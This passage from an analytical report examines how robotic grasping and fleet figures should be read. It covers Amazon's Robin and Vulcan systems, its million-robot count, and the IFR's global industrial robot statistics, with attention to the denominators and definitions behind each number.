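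One of the 17 items, a small, flat pair of scissors, accounted for 40% of the failed grasps in the long test, so leaving it out would have raised the success rate.

Three other teams had higher grasp success than Cartman in the final, at 79%, 78% and 66%, but they scored 170, 30 and 115 points respectively, against Cartman's 272. The team with 78% took twice as long per attempt as Cartman and incurred seven penalties while handling 14 items. A grasp counted as successful whenever the robot lifted an item, even if only to move it out of the way.

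Morrison and colleagues compare Cartman's speed, about 120 picks an hour, with about 400 for people. The robot's figure counts attempts and is 30% of the human rate. Cartman made 86 successful grasps an hour in the long test (22% of the human rate) and stowed or picked 51 items an hour in the final (13%).

### Robin's parcel arms

Amazon's Robin arms use suction cups to lift parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt and place each one on a small mobile robot. Robin doesn't have to find a particular parcel, so it can start with the easiest. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on about 395,000 past picks to predict whether a pick will succeed. Arms using the model handled more than 200 million packages with a 98% success rate.

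The researchers also compared the learned model with hand-written rules in two tests, and both gave lower rates.

| Test | Picks per method | Hand-written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | about 90,000 | 95.02% | 96.20% |
| Fleet-wide | about 1.16 million | 92.28% | 93.73% |

In the validation test, the arms could place their suction cups at random points up to 30 cm from a package's centre, which probably made the work harder than usual. The fleet-wide test may have covered different sites or tools. Someone who compared 93.73% from one test with 98% from normal operation would wrongly infer a large improvement.

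The differences within each test are much more reliable, because both methods handled similar parcels over the same period. The learned model reduced failures by 24% in the first test and 19% in the second. With more than a million picks per method, chance would typically move a success rate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Maintenance affects the error rate too. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of their model's mistakes to hardware faults such as failing suction cups. An operator who replaced the cups more often could report fewer errors with the same software.

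The number of packages handled is even harder to interpret. Four months after the first paper, *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reported a total of more than 2 billion packages and a maximum of 6 million a day. The first paper's total was about a tenth as large because it covered only an evaluation period. Four months of growth could not explain the difference, since the extra 1.8 billion packages would take 300 days even at the maximum rate.

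Amazon reports having more than 1,000 Robin arms. If it had that many on its busiest days, the average arm handled at most 6,000 packages on each of those days, or 250 an hour if it ran around the clock. Amazon also reports that errors by Robin's vision system fell tenfold in the six months after its introduction in 2020. Vision errors are only one cause of failed picks, so the overall error rate may have fallen much less.

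### Stowing items with Vulcan

Amazon uses the name Vulcan for two systems, one that puts items into tall fabric shelving units called pods and one that takes them out. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* explains that the company's earlier arms move mainly through free space, whereas Vulcan can hardly reach into a compartment without touching other items. Vulcan's tools measure force so that it can back off before it presses too hard.

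*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing system. A person takes incoming items out of plastic tubs, sets aside any that are damaged or unsuitable, such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor that feeds three robot cells. Each cell holds up to 32 items in a rack. Cameras scan the pod, and software matches an item to one of up to 52 compartments.

One manipulator then pulls aside the elastic bands that keep stock from falling out. A second can push stock aside with a thin metal plank before small conveyors in its gripper feed in the new item.

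The system has made more than 500,000 stows. Human observers checked the outcomes of the most recent 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.86% | – |
| Item not inserted but still in the gripper | 9.31% | The robot returns it to the rack |
| Item falls to the floor | 3.77% | A person deals with it |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | A person deals with it |
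| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | Someone should correct it |

About two thirds of the unsuccessful attempts caused only a delay. Damage was the rarest outcome but may matter most, because Hudson and colleagues write that the system would not be commercially viable unless damage stayed very low. At the speed given below, a cell running 20 hours a day would drop about 200 items and damage about 13 each day.

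In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, 92% of the 243 stowed by people working on the same floor. The human rate depends partly on how the warehouse divides the work, because people slow down when they need a step ladder to reach the top shelves. The researchers estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would raise the human rate by 4.5%, to about 254 items an hour. The robots would then be at about 88% of human speed, even if their own rate stayed the same.

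The per-robot comparison also leaves out the person who feeds the cells. Three cells together stow 672 items an hour, 2.8 times what one person stows by hand. At the error rates in the table, they cause about 38 defects an hour. If a person needed a minute to deal with each defect, output would fall to about 410 items per hour of human work, or 1.7 times the manual rate.

The robot's results also depend heavily on how full the shelves are. Hudson and colleagues publish the number of attempts and the average time for each outcome, which makes it possible to calculate a rate for each kind of stow:

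| Kind of stow | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average time per attempt | Successful stows per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into free space | 80% | 90.7% | 11.3 s | 290 |
| After pushing stock aside | 20% | 66.7% | 15.4 s | 156 |
| All | 100% | 85.9% | 12.1 s | 255 |

These hourly rates exclude pod changes and stoppages. If the warehouse became fuller and half of all attempts required pushing stock aside, the same robot's success rate would fall to 79% and its hourly rate to about 212.

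### Throughput after interventions

A robot also loses time when it stops and waits for a person. Effective throughput, the number of good picks or stows an hour after these losses, is

G = 3600·s / (c + q·d)

where s is the success rate, c the cycle time in seconds, q the number of interventions per attempt, and d the seconds lost in each. An average attempt takes c seconds plus q·d seconds of lost time. Dividing 3,600 by that sum gives the number of attempts in an hour, of which a share s succeeds.

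As an invented example, take an arm with a 12-second cycle and a 95% success rate that loses two minutes in each intervention.

| Change | Interventions | Good picks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 20 attempts | 190 |
| Success rate rises to 99% | 1 in 20 attempts | 198 |
| Help takes 30 seconds instead of two minutes | 1 in 20 attempts | 253 |
| Arm needs help less often | 1 in 200 attempts | 271 |

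Raising the success rate adds only 8 picks an hour, while reducing interventions tenfold adds 81. Faster help, for example from a remote operator, can provide much of that gain, so better staffing can improve throughput a great deal even if the arm gets stuck as often as before.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the time the stowing system lost. Its average attempt took 12.1 seconds. Changing pods takes about 6 seconds and happens about once every eight successful stows, which adds 0.6 seconds per attempt. At that pace, the robot would stow roughly 240 items an hour.

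The actual figure of 224 implies that the robot lost another second per attempt. If two-minute stoppages caused all of that loss, they would have happened about once every 115 attempts, or slightly more than twice an hour. They may have been less frequent, because the robot also loses time when a pod arrives with no usable space. The estimate also assumes that the 100,000 attempts were typical of March.

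The formula omits human work that doesn't stop the robot. Feeding the cells has no effect on q or d, and neither does picking up fallen items while the robot keeps running. A complete report would give the minutes of human work per thousand items alongside throughput.

### Scoring a learned model by items per hour

Hudson and colleagues also used throughput to judge a learned model. The standard software favoured the kinds of movement that had succeeded most often. The learned model estimated how likely each combination of item, compartment and movement was to succeed and how long it would take. The system used these estimates to choose the combination expected to raise items per hour the most.

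Scoring by success rate alone would favor a model that avoids tight spaces, even if it sent pods away half empty. Avoiding tight spaces lowers a throughput score because the robot can't stow anything while the next pod moves into place. The best model may therefore fail more often than one that attempts only easy stows.

The researchers randomly assigned the pods arriving at one cell to either a learned model or the standard software. The learned model stowed 326 items an hour over 227 pods, and the standard software stowed 307.6 over 695 pods. The 6% gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

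The same standard software had averaged 224 items an hour in March. The gap between its two results is more than four times the gain from the learned model. Fewer stoppages can't explain the whole gap. Even with no failures, 307.6 stows an hour would require cycles of at most 11.7 seconds, which is shorter than the average in the 100,000 attempts. The test cell probably received emptier pods or easier items. The test is good evidence that the learned model is better, but not that the system can stow more than 300 items an hour in ordinary work.

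The learned model chose among movements that engineers had programmed. Park and colleagues also tried policies that learn the movements themselves. In early tests on real robots, they found that these succeeded about as often as the programmed ones, though success rates do not show which is faster.

### Picking items with Vulcan

Picking is harder in one respect, because the customer has already chosen the item. The robot must find it in a compartment that typically holds two to eight items and pull it out sideways without dragging out the others. Park and colleagues tested their system in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday. It processed more than 12,000 requests, and they report a success rate of over 90%.

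That rate comes from detailed records for January to March:

| Stage | Requests | Share of assigned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to take the item out | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Item taken out successfully | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The robot succeeded in 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of assigned requests. Most of the difference comes from requests where the robot opened the elastic bands, looked into the compartment, found no safe way to take the item and sent the request to a person. The records cover only about half of the 12,000 requests, from after the researchers had fixed many early problems.

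Software filtered the requests before they reached the robot. It examined photographs of each compartment and rejected any item that it could not identify, that other items blocked, that had too little room to move past the shelf's frame, or that had no surface suitable for suction. People picked the rejected items.

This check reduced the share of requests for which the robot failed to find a plan from more than 60% to less than 20%. Without the check, if the robot still succeeded in 91% of its attempts, it would complete at most about 36% of requests. The same arm could therefore have a success rate of 36%, 71% or 91%, depending on the denominator.

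Filtering requests before they reach the robot makes sense in a warehouse, because when a robot rejects an item at the station, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a person, which adds to traffic on the floor. But a success rate means little without the share of requests that passed the filter. Park and colleagues designed the system to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If it reached that share and still completed 71.5% of assigned requests, it would pick about 57% of everything customers ordered from the pods.

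The kind of error also matters, because a missed item delays the work while a wrong one can reach a customer if nobody notices. In 5,157 attempts, the robot missed the item 308 times, pulled out more than one item 121 times and took the wrong item 16 times. It dropped an item outside the conveyor 20 times and damaged one 7 times. The damage rate of 0.14% is lower than the stowing system's 0.24%, but it is based on only seven cases, and its 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.28% includes the stowing system's rate.

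One improvement is easier to assess because it does not depend on a change in the items. The robot tracked each item with a camera and could correct its movement if the item shifted or the suction failed. Park and colleagues found that without these corrections, 86% of the 5,157 attempts (4,447) would have succeeded instead of 91% (4,690).

A robot can also have a high success rate but low output. At six hours each weekday, 4,690 successful picks in three months come to about 12 an hour. This rate doesn't measure the robot's maximum speed, since it may have spent much of the time waiting for requests or repairs. In February, the researchers added a second picking unit to the station, which doubled its capacity without using more floor space. Picks per station could therefore double even though each arm worked as before.

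News reports have sometimes confused Vulcan's stowing and picking systems. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Vulcan had processed more than 500,000 orders at sites in Hamburg and Spokane, Washington. That number matches the count of stows, in which the robot puts stock away without filling a customer order. Treating it as a count of picked orders would overstate the picking system's output about fortyfold.

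### Why rates do not compare across tasks

Plus One Robotics streamed a run in which its parcel-handling system made about 2,500 picks an hour, eleven times the rate of Amazon's stowing robots. This does not make Plus One's technology eleven times as capable, because a parcel-sorting robot can take whichever parcel is easiest to reach and doesn't have to fit it into a crowded compartment.

The 2017 challenge showed the benefit of letting a robot choose which item to pick up next. The top five teams stowed at similar, steady rates when they could take any item. When they had to find particular items, all the teams slowed down as the remaining ones became harder to reach, and many stopped early.

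People made the seven billion picks that Locus Robotics reports. The company's robots carry containers through the warehouse, while workers take the items from the shelves. The count measures how much work passed through warehouses that use the robots, not whether the robots can grasp items.

| System | What counts as one unit | Who or what determines the item | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
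| Plus One | Parcel moved | Robot takes any parcel within reach | About 2,500 an hour |
| Robin | Parcel moved from belt to mobile robot | Robot takes any parcel within reach | 98% success |
| Vulcan, stowing | Item placed in a compartment | Robot chooses from up to 32 | 224 an hour, 86% success |
| Vulcan, picking | Ordered item taken out of a compartment | Customer's order | 91% of attempts |
| Locus | Item picked by a person | Customer's order | 7 billion in total |

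### What a valid trend needs

To measure progress, an operator would have to keep the item mix, the eligibility rule and the definition of error the same from year to year, because even small changes can mislead. If the share of stows that require pushing stock aside fell from 20% to 10%, the overall success rate would rise from 86% to 88% without the robot improving at either kind of stow. Publishing a separate rate for each kind would let analysts combine them in fixed proportions and remove the effect of the changing mix.

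A changing eligibility rule can also hide progress. Park and colleagues plan to relax their filter as the picking system improves, so that the system receives harder items. Its success rate could then stay at 91% for years while it took over more of the work. The share of all customer requests that the system completes would show the improvement.

Definitions of error differ even within Amazon. Li and colleagues count cases where the robot finds no workable pick as a type of failure, while Park and colleagues exclude such cases from their 91% figure.

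None of these results forms a trend yet. The Amazon challenge came close because it ran for three years with outside judges, but in 2017 the organisers changed the task by letting teams design their own storage and introducing the unfamiliar items. Robin's fleet-wide test compared methods carefully, but only in one period.

The stowing study is the best starting point because people checked every outcome and the categories are clear. A second batch of 100,000 attempts, with separate results for each kind of stow, would show whether the robots had improved. Hudson and colleagues expect mature versions to reduce unproductive attempts from 9% to about 3%. If all the attempts that were no longer unproductive succeeded, the overall success rate would be about 92%.

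In October 2026, Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, still described Vulcan's performance using the picking results from early 2025. It reported that Amazon had only a few thousand arms among more than a million robots, and expected the number of arms to more than double during 2026.

Vulcan seems to have spread more slowly than planned. Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that the Spokane trial had grown from 6 robots to 30, and Hogg (2025) wrote that Amazon would introduce more in the US and Germany in 2026. By October 2026, Amazon expected wider use in 2027, according to Huxiu. The error rates might explain the delay, but so could cost or the work of refitting warehouses.

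In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). According to a note added to the announcement in February 2026, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, although the underlying technology will remain in use.

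## What Amazon's count of a million robots contains

On 30 June 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025) quotes the company's claim to have the world's largest fleet of industrial mobile robots. Most of these robots carry shelves, a task robots could already do when Amazon bought its first ones in 2012.

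### From Kiva Systems to a million

Amazon entered robotics by buying Kiva Systems, whose robots already brought whole shelving units to workers, who would otherwise have walked the aisles to collect each item. It paid $775 million for the Massachusetts company, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses*.

A trade blog, *Amazon’s relentless march towards total global roboticization* (2025), puts Amazon's early fleet at 1,000 robots. The fleet had to double ten times to reach a million, about once every 15 months. The starting figure is rough, but if the early fleet was twice as large, the average doubling time would be only about two months longer.

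Growth has since slowed. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, puts the fleet at roughly 750,000 in 2023. From then until it reached a million, the fleet grew at a rate that would double it every three and a half to six years, depending on when in 2023 it reached 750,000.

Amazon updates its published robot count in large steps. When it introduced Vulcan in May 2025, it still gave the total as more than 750,000. Less than two months later, it announced its millionth robot. Amazon is very unlikely to have added 250,000 robots in that time. A chart of the announcements would show no growth for more than a year and then a sudden jump.

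The latest figure is no more precise. On an earnings call in October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited a million robots at work, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts a Million Robots Behind Its AI Ambitions* (2026). Koetsier (2026), a journalist, guesses in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* that the number may be as high as 1.5 million. The fleet could therefore have grown by half since June 2025 or hardly at all.

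Amazon's announced million may also include robots it has retired, because the company has described its total as the robots it has "developed, produced, and deployed" since 2012.

### Shelf carriers, free-moving robots and arms

Amazon doesn't publish how many robots of each model it has. Most are mobile machines that bring shelves to workers, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), which cites BBC News. Only a few thousand are robotic arms.

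| Kind of machine | Amazon's models | Where it works | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive units that carry shelves | Hercules, Titan | A marked floor closed to most employees | Most of the million |
| Mobile robots that move among people | Proteus | Open floor, often near the loading docks | Not published |
| Arms that handle items or parcels | Robin, Cardinal, Sparrow, Vulcan | Workstations | A few thousand |

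If "a few thousand" means 5,000, robot arms make up 0.5% of the fleet. The number of Proteus robots is harder to estimate. After a warehouse tour that year, Fortune (2024) reported seeing dozens of mobile robots that could work near people without a barrier.

Amazon's lists also mix different kinds of equipment. The company counts eight "robotics systems" at its newest type of warehouse, including a storage system and a machine that makes paper bags to fit each order. It doesn't say whether such machines count toward the million.

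### How a drive unit works

Hercules is the standard drive unit. Central software sends it to a pod like those Vulcan works with. The robot drives underneath, lifts the pod and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item a customer ordered. It uses a camera to find its position from a grid of coded markers on the floor.

The building makes this job much easier. The robot uses the markers to locate itself, so it doesn't have to recognise its surroundings. Only authorised specialists may enter the area, so the robot seldom meets a person. It also lifts the whole pod, whatever the pod contains. The person at the workstation handles the individual items, such as a book or a bottle of shampoo, which need different grips.

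Hercules therefore needs little adaptive autonomy, though it is not purely fixed automation. Its route changes with each order, it decides some of its own movements, and a forward-facing 3D camera helps it tell people, pods and other robots apart. Proteus has a harder task because it must avoid obstacles and find its way around a site without floor markers.

Amazon's Hercules drive unit is easier to deploy in large numbers than the previous model. According to Huxiu, it is about 20 cm tall instead of 30 cm, which leaves more room for stock. It can lift about 567 kg, and it is easier to build and maintain because it has half as many parts. In 2017 Amazon introduced it at six European sites within three months.

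BTW Media argues that reaching a million robots shows that Amazon can manufacture, charge, maintain and coordinate them across more than 300 sites. That is a considerable achievement, but it doesn't help a robot arm find a safe way to take an item out of a crowded compartment.

Better software can reduce the number of robots a company needs. Silicon Canals reports Amazon's claim that DeepFleet, an AI system that directs robot traffic, has cut robots' travel time by 10%. FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* says Amazon designed the system to achieve a 10% improvement, so the figure may be a target rather than a measured result. If robots spent all their working time travelling, a 10% cut would let 900,000 robots do the work of a million.

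### How much of the work robots do

The share of items that arms handle without a person touching them would be a better measure of capability. Amazon doesn't publish that share. Several other figures look similar, partly because they all happen to be 75%:

| Figure | What it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer orders | Orders in which robots play some role | Amazon |
| About 75% of item types | Stored items that Vulcan can pick and stow | Amazon |
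| Up to 75% faster | Identifying and storing stock with Sequoia, a container storage system | Amazon |
| 75% of operations | The share Amazon aims to automate | Internal documents seen by the New York Times |

An order counts toward the first figure even if a drive unit only carried the shelf and people did everything else. Amazon could raise that figure to nearly 100% by installing drive units in its remaining warehouses, without using any more robotic arms.

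The figure for Vulcan describes the range of items it can handle, not the amount of work it does. A robot that can handle three quarters of all item types could still move only a tiny fraction of Amazon's stock if it works at just two sites. Amazon's statement that Sparrow can handle more than 200 million different products also describes range.

### Parcels per employee and employees per site

Output per employee is an alternative to counting robots, but robots probably account for only part of its growth at Amazon. GeekWire, a technology news site, cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that packages shipped per employee rose from 175 a year to nearly 3,870 over the past decade. GeekWire attributes the rise to automation.

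The starting figure is implausibly low for a measure of warehouse output, at less than one package per employee per working day. The people who worked alongside Vulcan stowed 243 items an hour. The Journal probably counted only packages that Amazon delivered itself, at a time when outside carriers handled most of its deliveries. Much of the 22-fold increase would then come from Amazon hiring drivers and contractors to take over deliveries, rather than from better robots.

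The recent figure does allow a rough estimate of how much of the work robot arms do. FreightWaves gives Amazon 1.56 million employees in early 2025. At 3,870 packages each, they shipped about 6 billion a year, or 16.5 million a day. Robin's maximum of 6 million packages a day, reported in 2023, would be more than a third of that.

This estimate is rough because it compares one year's busiest day with a later year's average, and some packages may pass more than one arm. But Amazon's roughly one thousand Robin arms probably handled a substantial share of its parcels, though they make up only about 0.1% of the fleet. The total robot count doesn't reflect this because it gives each machine equal weight.

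The Journal also found that Amazon averaged about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years. This figure depends heavily on the kinds of buildings Amazon opens. Suppose a company has 100 warehouses with 1,000 employees each and opens 100 delivery depots with 200 each. Its average staffing falls from 1,000 to 600 per building, even though it has hired 20,000 people and replaced nobody.

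Comparing the number of robots with the number of employees has a similar weakness. Silicon Canals points out that the total workforce includes office staff and suggests comparing the robots with about 1.2 million operations workers instead. That is a fairer comparison of size, but a drive unit mainly saves a worker from walking and can't do the rest of the job.

### The Shreveport warehouse

Amazon's site in Shreveport, Louisiana, is a better test because the company installed its newer machines there at every main stage of the work. Amazon says the building has five floors, more than 3 million square feet of space and thousands of mobile robots. The site's Sequoia storage system holds more than 30 million items, five times as many as the first Sequoia system in Houston.

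Amazon expects the site to employ 2,500 people once it is fully running, nearly four times the company's average per facility. One of Amazon's most automated sites therefore raises that average, because the site is so large. A useful comparison would need a conventional warehouse that handles the same volume and kinds of goods.

The company gives three separate figures of 25% for this type of site:

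- It has cut the time needed to process orders by up to 25%. This doesn't necessarily save labour, because an order can move faster simply by spending less time waiting between stages.
- Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, estimated that the technology would raise productivity by 25%. If that means output per employee, 2,500 people could do work that would otherwise take 3,125.
- Amazon aims to improve its cost to serve customers by 25% during peak seasons. This is a target, and it also depends on wages and equipment prices.

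The productivity estimate comes closest to measuring capability, but it covers the whole system. Some of the gain may come from a better building layout or from Sequoia's larger capacity. Amazon says its most automated sites need 30% more employees in maintenance, reliability and engineering, but it doesn't make clear whether the productivity estimate includes them.

### Reported hiring plans

The most widely reported staffing figures come from leaked documents, not from Amazon's announcements. According to a New York Times report on the documents, summarised by Fortune (2025), robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US by 2027, or about 13% of its US workforce of almost 1.2 million. The Times wrote that Amazon was close to replacing more than half a million jobs with robots.

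Amazon's public position sounds very different. Its chief roboticist, Tye Brady, has said that robots replace tasks, not long-serving employees. When Fortune (2025) asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might employ fewer as Vulcan took on more work, he insisted it would not. He argued that more robots would lead to more orders, and so to more unusual cases and errors for people to handle. Amazon had also said at Shreveport's launch that it expected its headcount to keep growing. Neither statement addresses the documents directly.

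The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because avoiding a hire is different from cutting a job. Suppose orders at Brady's warehouse rise by 25% and robots raise output per employee by the same amount. The warehouse still employs 1,000 people, but it would have needed 1,250 without the robots. Amazon could truthfully report no job losses while its internal plan recorded 250 avoided hires.

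Hiring since then doesn't show whether robots have reduced Amazon's need for permanent staff. Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the US in 2026, up from 250,000 the year before, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The 20% increase suggests that Amazon still relies heavily on people when demand peaks. But a robot bought for the holidays would stand idle for much of the year, so seasonal hiring could rise even as robots reduced the need for permanent staff.

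Measured across Amazon's total workforce, however, output per employee has probably risen. InternetUA puts the workforce at more than 1.5 million in October 2026, close to the early 2025 figure. Meanwhile, the number of units customers bought rose 17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Statementdog's earnings call transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That increase was inflated because Prime Day took place in the second quarter in 2026 but not in 2025. Cuts to office staff or greater use of contractors could also explain the rise in output per employee.

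### How newer machines affect the count

The fleet count mainly measures how widely Amazon has deployed robots based on Kiva's design, and newer kinds of machines have barely changed that. Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026, but this would hardly affect the total. If Amazon had 5,000 arms and added another 5,000, the total would rise by 0.5%. Adding 50,000 drive units would raise it by 5% without enabling the fleet to do anything new.

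Amazon's count doesn't reflect improvements to existing robots. In June 2026 Amazon introduced an upgraded Proteus that people can direct in plain language (Dent, 2026, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*). The upgraded robot was part of a €10 billion investment in Amazon's European warehouses (Reuters, 2026, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*). Each upgraded Proteus counts as one robot, the same as a Hercules that follows floor markers.

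Amazon is also building robot factories in Austin, Texas, and Greenwood, Indiana, according to InternetUA. Their output will raise the count whether they make arms or shelf carriers. To show how widely it uses the newer machines, Amazon would have to publish the number of arms in use and the share of items they handle.

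## The worldwide count of industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, has published figures for factories worldwide since 1993. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), 5 million industrial robots were in service in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, up 11%. Few robot statistics cover so many countries for so long, but the figures don't distinguish robots that can adapt to new objects from those that can't.

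### What IFR counts

IFR largely follows the ISO definition of an industrial robot, which is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. An axis is a direction in which the robot moves or turns. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) defines a robot as reprogrammable if people can change its motions without rebuilding it, multipurpose if they can convert it to a different job, and automatically controlled if it follows a task program.

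The definition excludes machines built for a single job, such as automated storage systems. It also excludes mobile robots without arms, such as Amazon's drive units, which IFR classes as service robots. When a mobile robot carries an arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so adding the two totals counts that machine twice.

Most major suppliers tell the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) how many robots they installed in each country, industry and application, and national associations fill many of the gaps. Suppliers often know only when they shipped a robot, so the IFR also accepts shipment figures. A robot shipped in December may not be installed until the next year, and a reseller may send it to another country. The count also misses robots that companies build for their own use, as Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) note in *Tracking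 the Rise of Robots*, a review of the data.

The totals are good estimates but not exact. IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022) gave 517,385 installations for 2021, a figure since revised to about 526,000. For 2024, IFR counted 542,000 installations, while the market research firm Interact Analysis counted just over 505,000 shipments, according to The Robot Report (2025). That 7% gap is larger than any annual change in IFR's total between 2021 and 2024.

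### How long a robot lasts

IFR estimates the number of robots in service from past installations. For every country except Japan, whose robot association reports its own figure, IFR assumes that each robot works for 12 years and then leaves service. The operational stock in year t is

S_t = I_t + I_(t−1) + … + I_(t−11)

where I is the number of robots installed in a year. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average life might be closer to 15 years. Müller expects the low-cost robots that have become popular recently to last less than five.

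Inzonex's *Industrial robot installations worldwide* lists IFR's annual figures for 2021 to 2024, and Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) gives 603,000 for 2025. Installations over those five years total about 2.8 million, so assuming that robots last five years would nearly halve the stock figure.

| Assumed service life | Robots in service, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.8 million |
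| 12 years, but 5 years for one robot in five | about 4.6 million |
| 12 years (IFR) | 5 million |
| 15 years | about 5.5 million |

The 15-year figure is approximate. IFR's stock rose 9% from 4.66 million after 603,000 installations, which implies that about 180,000 robots from 2013 dropped out of the count. The estimate assumes that factories installed similar numbers in 2011 and 2012.

The assumed service life has much less effect on the recent growth rate. With a five-year life, the stock would have grown by 8% in 2025 instead of 9%.

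The 12-year rule also makes the stock slow to react, because its annual change depends on two years of installations that are 12 years apart:

S_t − S_(t−1) = I_t − I_(t−12)

Installations hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the stock grew by 9% in 2024 because far fewer robots dropped out of the count than entered it. The 254,000 robots installed in 2015 will drop out in 2027, but the stock will reach another record even if factories install only half as many robots that year as in 2025. Annual installations are therefore a better guide to current demand.

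### Opposite movements in 2025

If better robots were the main reason factories bought more of them in 2025, installations should have risen in most countries where those robots were on sale. They moved in opposite directions instead:

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
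| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Italy | about 7,800 | −11% |
| Brazil | almost 4,300 | +38% |

China accounted for nearly all of the world's growth in robot installations from 2024 to 2025. Subtracting its installations from the total leaves about 247,000 robots for the rest of the world in 2024 and 249,000 in 2025.

The largest suppliers sell their robots internationally. Japanese companies earned 47% of the world's robot revenue in 2024, according to Robotics 24/7's *Global industrial robot shipments declined in 2024, recovery expected in 2025*. Factories in Japan could buy those companies' robots as easily as factories elsewhere, but robot installations in Japan fell 19% in 2025.

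Popa reports that foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese brands. The increase in China therefore seems to have come from stronger demand for robots of all kinds, not from a technical advance by Chinese manufacturers, whose cheap models are less common elsewhere.

Investment by carmakers explains some of the differences. Brazil's car industry installed almost 2,100 robots, more than three times as many as in 2024. IFR thinks the likely reason is that Chinese carmakers were building factories there. In the rest of Brazilian industry, installations fell by about 10%. Chinese carmakers also installed 38% more robots at home. IFR expects that demand in South Korea may grow in 2027, when new investments by the car industry take effect.

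Robot orders in other Chinese industries can be erratic. Food and drink manufacturers installed 86% more robots in 2024 and then 37% fewer in 2025. Installations in the textile industry fell by 92% in 2025, although robots' ability to handle cloth had not declined. In a small market, a few large orders can cause such swings.

Government policy probably also matters, but its effect is harder to isolate. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. She is also an executive at Teradyne Robotics, and robot makers have an interest in government support. The strategy was already in force in 2024, so it can't by itself explain why installations jumped in 2025. IFR also says that trade and industrial policies are leading manufacturers to relocate, which may have contributed to the increase in the US.

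Comparing countries within a single year can't rule out a gradual effect from technology they all share. Annual installations worldwide rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, a rate of doubling about every eight years. Easier programming and better sensors probably contributed to that growth, but so did lower prices and the expansion of Chinese manufacturing, and the total doesn't separate their effects.

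### Programmed and adaptive arms

The ISO definition doesn't require an industrial robot to sense its surroundings. A robot counts as reprogrammable if a person can give it new motions, even if it can't work out new ones itself when a part arrives in the wrong place. Jurkat and colleagues call industrial robots "fully autonomous" because the machines need no human operator. An arm that repeats the same weld all day meets that description, but in the terms used here it is fixed automation.

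IFR sorts robots by mechanical structure, customer industry and application. It has no category for cameras, force sensors or learned control, so nobody can calculate the share of adaptive robots from its figures. Suppliers could provide only some of the missing data, because system integrators, the companies that build robots into complete production systems, may add a camera after the supplier has shipped the arm.

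A robot's application gives only a rough indication of its capability. IFR's class for packaging, picking and placing can include both an arm that lifts identical bottles from a fixed position and one that picks unfamiliar parts out of a bin. To protect suppliers' data, IFR also moves any figure based on fewer than four companies into a broader or "unspecified" class. Jurkat and colleagues found that between 1993 and 2019, an average of 27.7% of a country's robot stock had no specified application, though the share was lower in large markets.

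The number of robots in use does not always track their capability. If a hypothetical factory with 100 programmed arms replaces 20 of them with arms that can find and grasp unfamiliar parts, its count stays at 100. If it instead buys faster arms and needs only 80, the count falls. If it instead adds 20 more of the original model, the count rises to 120, although the factory's robots can do nothing new.

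As in Amazon's fleet, adaptive arms could spread quickly without much effect on the total. Even 50,000 more would add only 1% to the world's stock.

### Service robots and surgical robots

IFR publishes a separate count of service robots, which do useful work for people or equipment, mostly outside manufacturing. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of professional models at almost 250,000 in 2025. Transport and logistics robots were the largest group, at 117,500, followed by hospitality and cleaning robots. The count excludes robotaxis because IFR treats passenger transport as part of the car industry.

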